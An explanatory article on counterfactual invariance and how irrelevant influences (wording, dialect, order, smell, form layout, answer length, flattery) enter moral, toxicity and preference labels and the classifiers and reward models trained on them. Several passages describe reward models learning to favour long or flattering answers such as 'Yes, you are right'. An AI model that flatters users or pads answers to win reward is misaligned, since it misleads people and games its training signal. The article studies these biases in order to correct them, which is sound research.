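# Counterfactual invariance and the removal of irrelevant influences from moral, toxicity and preference labels

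## Labels, nuisance variables and counterfactual questions

A machine-learning model is counterfactually invariant to a property of its input if changing that property, and nothing else, never changes the output. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term to make precise an informal test in which someone alters a detail of a text and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, a program that sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable should give the same answer if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

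Researchers have since applied the idea to models that learn from human judgments about whether an act was wrong, whether a comment is toxic, or which of two answers is better. People making these judgments respond to wording, length, flattery and other things that arguably should not count. A model trained on their judgments may respond to the same things, or to others that the people ignored.

### Three kinds of label

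A label is a recorded human judgment of an item. Many moral labels come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers answer with a code, such as YTA if the poster is at fault, NTA if not, ESH if everyone is and NAH if no one is. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on 54,827 of these verdicts for 135 posts, about 400 for each. Most earlier work reduced the replies to a single label, either the majority verdict or that of the most popular commenter, whereas *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full spread of opinion on 22,451 posts.

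Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted only clear cases in ETHICS, the collection of more than 130,000 examples described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They paid online workers to write short scenarios, had other workers label them again, and discarded those with low agreement. They also took longer stories from Reddit, keeping only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement among voters. Filtering by agreement removes cases on which readers differ but doesn't remove an influence that all the readers share.

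The question behind toxicity labels is vaguer. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. They released nearly two million comments with human ratings. Annotators typically choose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives the same four options to language models instead of people. One version of its instructions adds that addressing someone as "you" is not toxic in itself, which in effect tells the labeller, in plain English, to disregard that feature.

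The best-known product of toxicity labels is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored short texts between 0 and 1 since 2017. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions to Perspective's annotators did not match its public definition. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions accepted either one. An annotator could therefore follow the instructions correctly and still label a comment toxic when it did not meet the definition.

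A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt someone picked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how companies that build language models buy these comparisons from specialist firms under detailed written instructions. Language models now supply many of the labels too, though Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

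### How a model learns from them

Developers train a classifier on moral verdicts or toxicity ratings, usually starting with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. For each moral scenario, the model outputs a probability p that the label is "wrong". If the annotators labeled the scenario "wrong", the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is −log p; otherwise, it is −log(1 − p). Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss. This calculation uses only the text and the label, not the annotator's reason for choosing the label.

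Preference labels are different in that they supply a winner and no score. A reward model recovers scores from winners, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 in 100 annotators would pick A. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the annotator picked B, it is −log 0.31, about 1.17. Training also corrects the two scores more when the annotator picked B, in proportion to 0.69 rather than 0.31. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only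 on the difference.

The reward model then scores new answers, and a language model learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, applies the same formula to the language model without a separate reward model.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person choosing or for the circumstances of the choice, so the scores absorb anything that consistently sways the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions and adds that real data often violate them.

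### Nuisance variables and counterfactual pairs

A nuisance variable, written Z, is a property that someone has decided should not affect the prediction. Common choices are the length of an answer and the ethnic group that a comment mentions. A relevant feature, which some papers call "core" or "causal", is a property that should affect the prediction. Researchers can specify relevant features in advance. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), annotators answered a list of questions about each action, including whether it causes a death, deceives someone or intentionally breaks a promise.

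A spurious correlation is an association in the data between the label and something judged irrelevant to it. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgment to the analyst, who decides for each application whether a dependence is spurious. For example, it may or may not be reasonable to use a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who train reward models to ignore length and flattery, likewise say in a footnote to *Beyond Reward Hacking* that the "true" causal relationships their model should learn are those the user believes to be true.

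A counterfactual pair is two versions of one item that differ only in the nuisance variable and whatever it causes to change. The definition includes these effects because few properties of a text change alone. If a reviewer had disliked the shoes, "great" would have become "bad", but the rest of the review would probably have been different too. Counterfactual pairs are often hard to produce. Wang and colleagues remark that nobody can easily write what a given 100-word answer would have been if it were 50 words long.

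When a pair is available, the test is simple. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to score how pleasant a situation is, using the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model. It gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7, although both describe the same cup. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 1.9 predicts that 87 people in 100 would rank the first situation as more pleasant.

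### The model's error and the annotators' error

A failure like the one with the cup can have two quite different causes, and the literature often runs them together.

In the first case, the annotators ignored the nuisance variable but the model learned to use it anyway. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which also happens to be the longer one in 80 of the pairs. The rule "pick the longer answer" then agrees with the annotators 80% of the time. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, so a model may well come to rely on it, at least partly.

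In the second case, the irrelevant feature influenced the annotators themselves. If the two answers are always equally accurate but annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time, a reward model that matches this rate exactly gives the longer answer an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This advantage correctly predicts what annotators will choose, but it also reproduces the error in their labels.

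Wang and colleagues mention both cases in one passage, first longer answers that are over-represented among the good ones and then annotators who favour answers that flatter them. Their causal diagram shows the second as an arrow directly from the nuisance variable to the label. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) also mixes the two cases. Its analysis assumes that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change, so it covers only the model's error, yet one of its examples is annotators who prefer longer answers of equal quality.

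In principle, showing both members of a counterfactual pair to annotators can reveal whether an error comes from the model or from their labels. If the annotators judge the two alike and the model does not, the error comes from the model, but if they also judge them differently, it comes at least partly from them. Without this check, the cause may never be known. For example, early versions of Jigsaw's Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Borkan and colleagues list who uses the forums, what the labellers think, and how the developers sampled the comments as possible sources of this sort of bias. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody outside Jigsaw can say which of these affected Perspective, because the company never documented who the annotators were or how they worked.

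More data of the same kind corrects neither error. This is easier to see with the annotators' error. With 100 comparisons between equally accurate answers, the estimated advantage of length might fall anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.3. With a million, it would be within 0.005 of 0.85. The additional labels measure the annotators' bias toward longer answers more precisely but do not remove it.

For the model's error, Moya and colleagues give a mathematical argument. They study a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of features, in the range where score differences are small. Take one relevant feature, quality, and one nuisance variable, length. For each comparison let q be the quality of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let z be the same difference in length. With unlimited data, the weight that training puts on length is then proportional to

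E[q²] · E[z] − E[qz] · E[q],

where E stands for the average over all comparisons. Two things can make this differ from zero. Chosen answers may be longer on average, so that E[z] is not zero, or differences in length may go along with differences in quality, so that E[qz] is not zero. Both are properties of the source of the data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, draw the consequence that further comparisons from that source leave the reliance where it was.

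Such training makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026). That summary is somewhat too strong, because the two terms can cancel. They cancel if annotators choose on quality alone, exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and the model measures quality without error, because length then adds no predictive information beyond quality. Real models measure quality imperfectly, so length can still help predict which response annotators choose.

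Moya, Semendinger and colleagues measured the size of the effect by training a language model with DPO to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly on 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, but its accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. A test using only new data from the original source would have missed these drops.

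### A broken promise

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows which features are nuisances. This is easy to know for the number of employees in an invented hotel, since the experimenters wrote the rule for quality themselves. Moral verdicts come with no such rule, as the following story illustrates.

*Tom had promised his friend Kevin that he would help him move house on Saturday. On Friday, Tom's manager offered him a day of overtime at double pay. Tom took the overtime, and Kevin moved house alone.*

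Annotators read about Tom, who breaks a promise for money, and record whether he acted wrongly. The text is then changed one detail at a time, but Tom still breaks his promise for the money in every version.

1. Tom and Kevin become Emeka and Darius. Should the verdict change? Does it matter if the new names suggest a different country, religion or generation?
2. The sentences change places, so that the story opens with Kevin carrying boxes alone and mentions the promise last. The facts are the same. Should the verdict be?
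3. Tom tells the story himself ("I had promised my friend..."), or Kevin does. Is the teller only a matter of style, or does it give the reader a reason to trust the account more or less?
4. A sentence at the beginning mentions that the bins outside Tom's building had not been emptied for weeks and that the stairwell stank. Tom's promise has nothing to do with the bins. Can the smell have anything to do with the verdict?
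5. Kevin becomes Tom's brother. Hendrycks and colleagues built one part of ETHICS around impartiality, the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and another around special obligations, which arise from a person's circumstances and prior commitments. Does a brother have a stronger claim to Tom's Saturday than a friend has, a weaker one, or the same?

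## How irrelevant influences get into human labels

In one version of Tom's story, the stairwell of his building stinks. An annotator reading a version that mentions no smell could still smell real bins through an open window. Either smell might lead the annotator to judge Tom more harshly, but only the stairwell smell can be found in the text.

A smell mentioned in a story can predict the verdict without influencing any annotator. Suppose half the stories in a collection come from a forum for complaints about neighbours, where bad smells are a common topic and most stories are about people behaving badly. Smells and the verdict "wrong" will then be correlated in the data even if every annotator ignores smells.

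With Z for the nuisance variable and an arrow for "affects", the possible paths are:

- Z → text → label: the influence changes what the annotator reads.
- Z → annotator → label: the influence acts on the annotator and leaves the text alone.
- Z ← source → label: the place an item came from affects both Z and the label, and Z itself does nothing to the label.

One influence can take several of these paths at once. Whether editing the text can remove it depends on which ones it takes.

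### Wording and context

The best-measured effect of wording comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. In a recent version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. A second wording describes the same two programs by how many people die, so that 600 people die under Program A.

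In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people being saved, and 79% did when they were worded in terms of people dying. Among the others, the figures were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who described themselves as experts on this effect were no less prone to it.

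The two texts may not mean quite the same thing. Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and read the number of deaths as a minimum too. Choosing differently would then make sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should produce the same gap wherever the problem appears in the questionnaire, but the gap shrank when respondents had just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording.

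Other rewordings have weaker effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested rewordings of five scenarios on moral philosophers and laypeople, and only the rewording of the disease problem significantly changed the philosophers' answers. In another scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording made no significant difference to the philosophers' answers. This is only weak evidence that training helps, because across all five scenarios the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the wording affected them.

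A developer can easily write both versions of the disease problem and require a model to answer them alike, but that does not settle which answer the model should give. No wording is obviously neutral, so nobody can work out from the 32% and 79% figures how many philosophers would choose the gamble on its merits.

Not every shift of this kind is an error. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 132 people about 20 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. Replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family, raised the preference for breaking the rule by about 12 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits without changing the outcome raised it by about 8. Sauter and Schirmer regard both details as morally relevant. But someone who believes in strict impartiality would call the 12-point increase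 a bias, and would also call it a bias if annotators judged Tom differently once Kevin became his brother.

### Dialect

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train toxicity classifiers, and estimated from the words in each tweet how likely it was to be in AAE. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection, which has about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second, which has about 100,000.

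The AAE tweets in the collections might have differed from the others in ways besides dialect, so these correlations do not prove that annotators reacted to the dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Some annotators saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were asked to consider the tweeter's likely race. Each tweet got five labels in each condition, and each annotator took part in only one condition.

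| Share of AAE tweets labelled offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could be offensive to anyone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offensive to you" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the differences must come from what the annotators knew or how they wanted to appear. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as white. The experiment is good evidence that the usual procedure of showing annotators only the tweet makes AAE look more offensive, but it does not establish that 30.1% is the correct figure.

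A classifier can add to the bias in the labels it is trained on. Sap and colleagues trained one on the smaller collection and tested it on tweets that annotators had not found offensive. It labeled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Both figures are measured against the annotators' labels, so this gap is in addition to any bias in the labels themselves. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also reports signs of racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter collections.

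Dialect is part of the text, so an editor can change it. Sap and colleagues give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as inoffensive. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Longer texts are harder to translate because the tone may change along with the dialect.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that answer length strongly affects what language models learn from reward models and often overshadows other features. This finding is about trained models, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from annotators liking long answers and how much comes from the association between length and quality.

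An invented example shows how to separate annotators' preference for longer answers from the association between length and accuracy. Annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers and pick the longer one 650 times, 150 more than an even split. In 600 of the pairs the two answers are equally accurate, and the annotators pick the longer one 330 times. In the other 400 they always pick the more accurate answer, which is the longer one 320 times. If they had ignored length, they would have picked the longer answer in about 300 of the equal pairs and 320 of the unequal ones, or about 620 in all. So about 120 of the 150 extra picks come from the association between length and accuracy, and about 30 from the preference for longer answers. The association may have a common cause, such as a writer's knowledge of the subject, which makes answers both longer and more accurate.

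Hurried annotators may also treat length and tidy formatting as signs of quality. Survey researchers have found that respondents often settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of weighing every option, as *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) notes. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long or has headings and bullet points, whereas checking its facts may take several minutes.

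Flattery depends on the prompt as well as the answer, since "Yes, you are right" flatters only someone who has expressed an opinion. So annotators are probably most open to flattery when they wrote the prompt themselves.

To study flattery, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of prompts in which a user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability and to the rejected response with 20% probability. The phrase therefore predicts the label only because of how they built the dataset. This imitates an association that comes from the source of the data, and provides little evidence of how strongly real annotators respond to flattery.

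Wang and colleagues' causal diagram has a direct arrow from length or flattery to the label, which is best read as an effect that bypasses the true quality of the answer. The effect must still pass through the text, because annotators learn how long or flattering an answer is only by reading it. An editor can therefore remove either influence, at least in principle, by cutting the padding or the compliment.

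### Order

The order in which people read moral scenarios affects their verdicts, even though the wording of each scenario is identical. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups.

Their later study with 497 philosophers included a scenario called Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. Respondents rated the act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came right after a scenario in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, or by dropping a person there through a trapdoor. A project that turned these averages into yes-or-no labels would record the same act as good or bad depending on its place in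 the questionnaire.

Respondents apparently try to be consistent with their first answer. When the pushing case came first, 45% rated it the same as Switch, compared with 24% when Switch came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to weaken the effect. They told half the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. Order also affected the 99 ethics professors whose answers the researchers could compare. Of those who saw Switch first, 26% rated the two cases alike, compared with 56% of those who saw it last.

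The evidence that order changes people's principles is much weaker. In the 2012 study, order affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The later study did not reproduce this effect. In that study, 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it last.

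Toxicity annotators usually label many comments in a row, and the earlier ones can affect how they judge the later ones. For example, someone who assumes that about half the comments are toxic may expect a harmless one after several toxic ones. Crowdsourcing platforms generally show all annotators of a batch the comments in the same order, so averaging their labels does not cancel the effect.

Editing a scenario can't remove an effect of its position. Researchers can shuffle the order for each annotator, or record it and adjust for it later. Shuffling would give Switch an average rating of about 3.7, halfway between 3.2 and 4.2. This average doesn't depend on one particular order, but people might give a different rating if order had no effect on them.

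Shuffling also affects what a model learns. A classifier receives only the text, with no record that the annotator had just read about a hiker. If the order is random, the effect looks like noise, but if Switch always follows the hiker, the harsher labels become correlated with the words "switch" and "sidetrack", and the classifier learns to rate stories with those words more harshly.

### Smells and disgust

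Psychologists have claimed that smells affect moral verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reviews older experiments that linked the smell of cinnamon rolls to more helpful behaviour and lawnmower noise to less. Most of the research on verdicts concerns disgust. In a well-known 2008 study, people in a room with a foul-smelling novelty spray judged various acts more harshly than people in a room without it. Another team later tried such a spray and found no effect.

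Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, including unpublished ones, and found an overall effect of d = 0.11, where d is the difference between the average ratings of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted person is harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if disgust had no effect.

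Even this estimate may be too high. The published experiments gave d = 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back disappointing results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard procedure to estimate how many small studies were missing and what they would have found. Adding ten such studies to the published ones reduced d to −0.01.

Their analysis left open the possibility that taste and smell influence moral judgment, since these seemed to have stronger effects than other sources of disgust. The most striking such result came from a 2011 experiment with 57 people. Those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged acts such as shoplifting and bribe-taking more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09). By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen tonic drinker would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen water drinker 78 times in 100.

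Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The combined effects were smaller than in the original, and their confidence intervals all included zero. In one further analysis, people given the bitter drink made harsher verdicts than those given water, but not harsher than those given fruit punch, so disgust is a doubtful explanation.

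*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, a study of 1,412 people, also reports no direct effect. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* reports a failed replication of a Japanese experiment in which people remembered something disgusting.

A bad smell where an annotator works is therefore probably a minor problem, and certainly a smaller one than the order of the scenarios. None of these experiments tested the effect of mentioning a smell in the scenario itself.

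### The annotation form

The layout of the labeling form is also outside the text, and its effects are well measured. Kern and colleagues showed the same 3,000 tweets to 917 annotators and randomly gave each annotator one of five forms. The forms had the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and differed only in how they arranged the questions.

| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
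|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators found the least hate speech and offensive language when both questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this form is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the two forms that separated the questions completely, annotators gave fewer positive answers to each question in the second half of the session than in the first. Kern and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have been tired by then.

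The forms changed these totals and also which tweets counted as hate speech. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of forms on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.60.

They then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each form. For offensive language, the four classifiers trained on forms with separate screens agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the one-screen classifier only at 0.68 to 0.75, so the form affected the models as well as the labels. However, a classifier was no better at predicting new labels from its own form than labels from the other forms. This suggests that the forms mostly made annotators stricter, more lenient or less careful in general, rather than leading each model to learn its own rule about particular words.

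Rewriting the tweets would not help here, because both versions of a tweet would go through the same form.

### Associations from the source of the data

Researchers rarely label a random sample of comments, because most comments are harmless and finding a few toxic ones would mean paying for thousands of labels. The smaller of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues studied began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. As a result, 77% of its tweets are labeled "offensive".

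This kind of search leaves out most harmless comments but keeps those that contain a listed word. The effect on the labels for AAE is hard to predict because some of the words are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use in a friendly way. If annotators recognised this, the search would add many harmless AAE tweets and could make AAE look less offensive than other English, but if they treated every listed word as an insult, it could make AAE look more offensive. The correlation of 0.42 combines the search's effect with the annotators' reactions, which is why the experiment with extra information about the tweet's author was necessary.

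*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely the label "toxic" follows certain words in the larger collection. The correlation was 0.67 for swear words, 0.26 for slurs and other possibly offensive terms for minorities, and only 0.04 for neutral terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Part of the correlation for swear words is legitimate, because people often swear to insult someone, although they also swear for emphasis or among friends. The low correlation for neutral terms suggests that not every collection has the same problem as the data from which Perspective learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

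Editing texts works best when an association comes only from their source. The stories about smelly stairwells, for example, came from a complaints forum, and their annotators paid no attention to smells. A researcher can delete the smell from some stories, add it to others and keep every label. The labels are still correct, and the smell no longer predicts them. Other traces of the forum remain, such as the word "landlord", and a model may use these instead.

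The same procedure can go wrong if the feature influenced the annotators. For example, annotators might label an inoffensive AAE tweet "offensive" because of its dialect. If a researcher then translates the tweet into white-aligned English and copies the label, the data contain two inoffensive tweets labelled "offensive". Across the dataset, such copies make the label independent of dialect but spread the original mistake. Correcting it requires new labels or a decision about which old ones to trust.

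### Influences that never vary

Researchers discovered all of these effects by comparing labels from different conditions. If Kern and colleagues had used only the one-screen form, they would have found hate speech in 26.8% of the tweets and had no reason to suspect that another form would give 33.5%. Their data would have either omitted the form or listed the same one for every label.

The same is true of a mood or a culture that all the annotators share. Suppose each recorded rating is the rating an annotator would give on reflection plus a constant c, the effect of the shared influence. The data contain only the sums, so an average rating of 4.2 could mean an average of 4.2 on reflection with c = 0, or 3.2 with c = 1. More labels from the same people would not show which is right.

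Counterfactual pairs do not reveal the constant either. If it raises the ratings of both versions of a story by 1, the difference between them stays the same, and a model that has learned the raised ratings can still treat the two versions alike. A shared attitude to something that varies, such as dialect, is a little easier to notice because it produces a correlation between African American English and the label. But if all the annotators come from one background, nobody can tell whether that correlation reflects the tweets or the annotators' background.

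To detect such an influence, researchers have to create the missing variation by using another form, hiring annotators in another country or repeating the work some years later. Suppose everyone who judged Tom grew up where people consider it normal to break a promise to a friend for a day's double pay. They might excuse him every time, even if researchers changed the names, the order of the sentences and the narrator. Nobody could tell from these stable labels that people elsewhere would have blamed him.

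## What counterfactual invariance requires and what data can show of it

Labels cannot reveal an influence that never varies. Once someone has named a nuisance variable, though, a single equation can state how a model should treat it. Veitch and colleagues write X for a text and X(z) for the text that would have existed if the nuisance variable Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

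f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

The equation means that the model would give the same output to the text produced by any value of the nuisance variable. It may fail only for texts that have no chance of occurring. If Z is the narrator of Tom's story, X(Tom) is Tom's account of that Saturday and X(Kevin) is Kevin's, and an invariant model gives both accounts the same verdict.

The equation does not involve the label, so a model that calls every act wrong is perfectly invariant. Developers therefore have to combine the requirement with ordinary training for accuracy.

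Hiding Z from a model does not make the model invariant to Z either, and the model may need Z as an input to be invariant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and charges by colour therefore overcharges this group. Suppose that the preference for red, X, is the sum of aggressiveness U and a group difference A. An insurer that knows A can calculate X − A = U and charge for aggressiveness alone.

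### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues divide the information in a text into three parts. Tom's story, with the narrator as Z, has all of them:

- The unaffected part, written X_Z^⊥, does not depend on Z but may affect the label. It includes the promise, the overtime and the fact that Kevin moved house alone.
- The inert part, X_Y^⊥, may depend on Z but has no causal link to the label. Whether the story has "I" or "he" belongs here, if readers don't care about pronouns.
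- The shared part, X_{Y∧Z}, has a causal link to both. If Tom tells the story, he may mention that he was behind with his rent, and readers may excuse him for it. Kevin would probably leave the rent out.

These three parts are parts of the information in the text, so nobody could mark them as separate passages, and nobody has to list what they contain. Veitch and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the part that Z does not affect. They also prove that this part is well defined whenever Z has discrete values, such as dialects or narrators.

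An ordinary model often uses the inert part because it is a clue to Z. If most stories told by the injured party are labeled "wrong", a model can infer the narrator from the pronouns and adjust its prediction, even though no annotator cared about pronouns.

### Which came first, the text or the label

What invariance looks like in data depends on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text. Veitch and colleagues draw a graph for each case:

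- Text causes label: unaffected part → label ← shared part ← Z → inert part
- Label causes text: unaffected part ← label → shared part ← Z → inert part

In both graphs, a dashed line also joins Z to the label. It represents an association in which neither causes the other. Z and the label may have a common cause, or the people who collected the data may have selected items based on both.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, choose between the graphs by asking whether the text or the label existed first. A film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes a review to express it, so the label causes the text. When other people annotate a finished text, the text causes the label, as with moral verdicts on Reddit posts, toxicity ratings and choices between two answers. Stories that workers write to order are an exception. If a worker was told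 to describe someone acting wrongly, the label came first, even if other workers confirm it later. A dataset that mixes such stories with stories labelled only after they were written fits neither graph.

Wang and colleagues draw a direct arrow from Z to the label to represent biased annotators. This arrow fits into the first graph beside the dashed line.

### What an invariant model must show in ordinary data

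A dataset normally contains only one version of each text, so nobody can use it to check the equation. Veitch and colleagues instead derive independence signatures, which are statistical independences that every invariant model must satisfy.

They use a standard rule for reading causal graphs. Two variables are independent if something blocks every route between them. A variable where two arrows on a route meet head to head blocks that route, unless the analysis holds the variable or one of its effects fixed. For example, talent and luck may be unrelated in general, but among contest winners the less talented were probably luckier. Any other variable blocks a route only when the analysis holds it fixed.

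The output of an invariant model depends only on the unaffected part, so the question is whether a route leads from there to Z. If the text causes the label, every such route passes through the label, where two arrows meet head to head. The label blocks them all, and the output is independent of Z:

f(X) ⊥ Z.

Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. A toxicity classifier satisfies demographic parity if it flags the same share of comments in each group. A reward model satisfies it with respect to length if short and long answers get the same distribution of scores.

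Selection changes the result. If the collectors chose items by both label and Z, then being in the dataset is an effect of the label, and the analysis holds it fixed because it contains no other items. The label no longer blocks the route. Comparing only items with the same label blocks it again:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where Y is the label.

This is equalized odds, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group among items with the same label. But fixing the label opens another route through the shared part, so Veitch and colleagues also require the association to be purely spurious. This means that once Z and the unaffected part are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

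If the label causes the text, the label lies on the path between Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, and it is not a collider (a point where two arrows meet). Conditioning on the label therefore blocks the path, so the signature is again equalized odds.

The choice between the two signatures, demographic parity and equalized odds, matters in practice. In a hypothetical set of 400 comments, 200 mention a religion and 200 do not, and half of each group is toxic. An invariant classifier flags 90% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones in both groups. The data collector then discards half of the harmless comments that mention a religion and half of the toxic comments that do not. The same classifier now flags 95 of the 150 remaining comments that mention a religion (63%) and 55 of the 150 that do not (37%). It fails demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, and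 a developer who forced the two overall rates to match would only make the classifier worse.

The opposite choice is needed when annotators are biased. Suppose 20 of 100 AAE tweets and 20 of 100 tweets in other English are truly offensive. Annotators label all 40 "offensive", along with another 20 AAE tweets because of their dialect. An invariant classifier that finds exactly the truly offensive tweets flags 20 in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But it fails equalized odds, because it flags only half of the AAE tweets labeled "offensive" and all of the other tweets with that label. A classifier that reproduced the annotators' labels exactly, including the biased ones, would satisfy equalized odds.

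Sap and colleagues compared how often their classifier flagged tweets that annotators had not found offensive. This comparison tests one half of equalized odds, so it could not have detected such copying.

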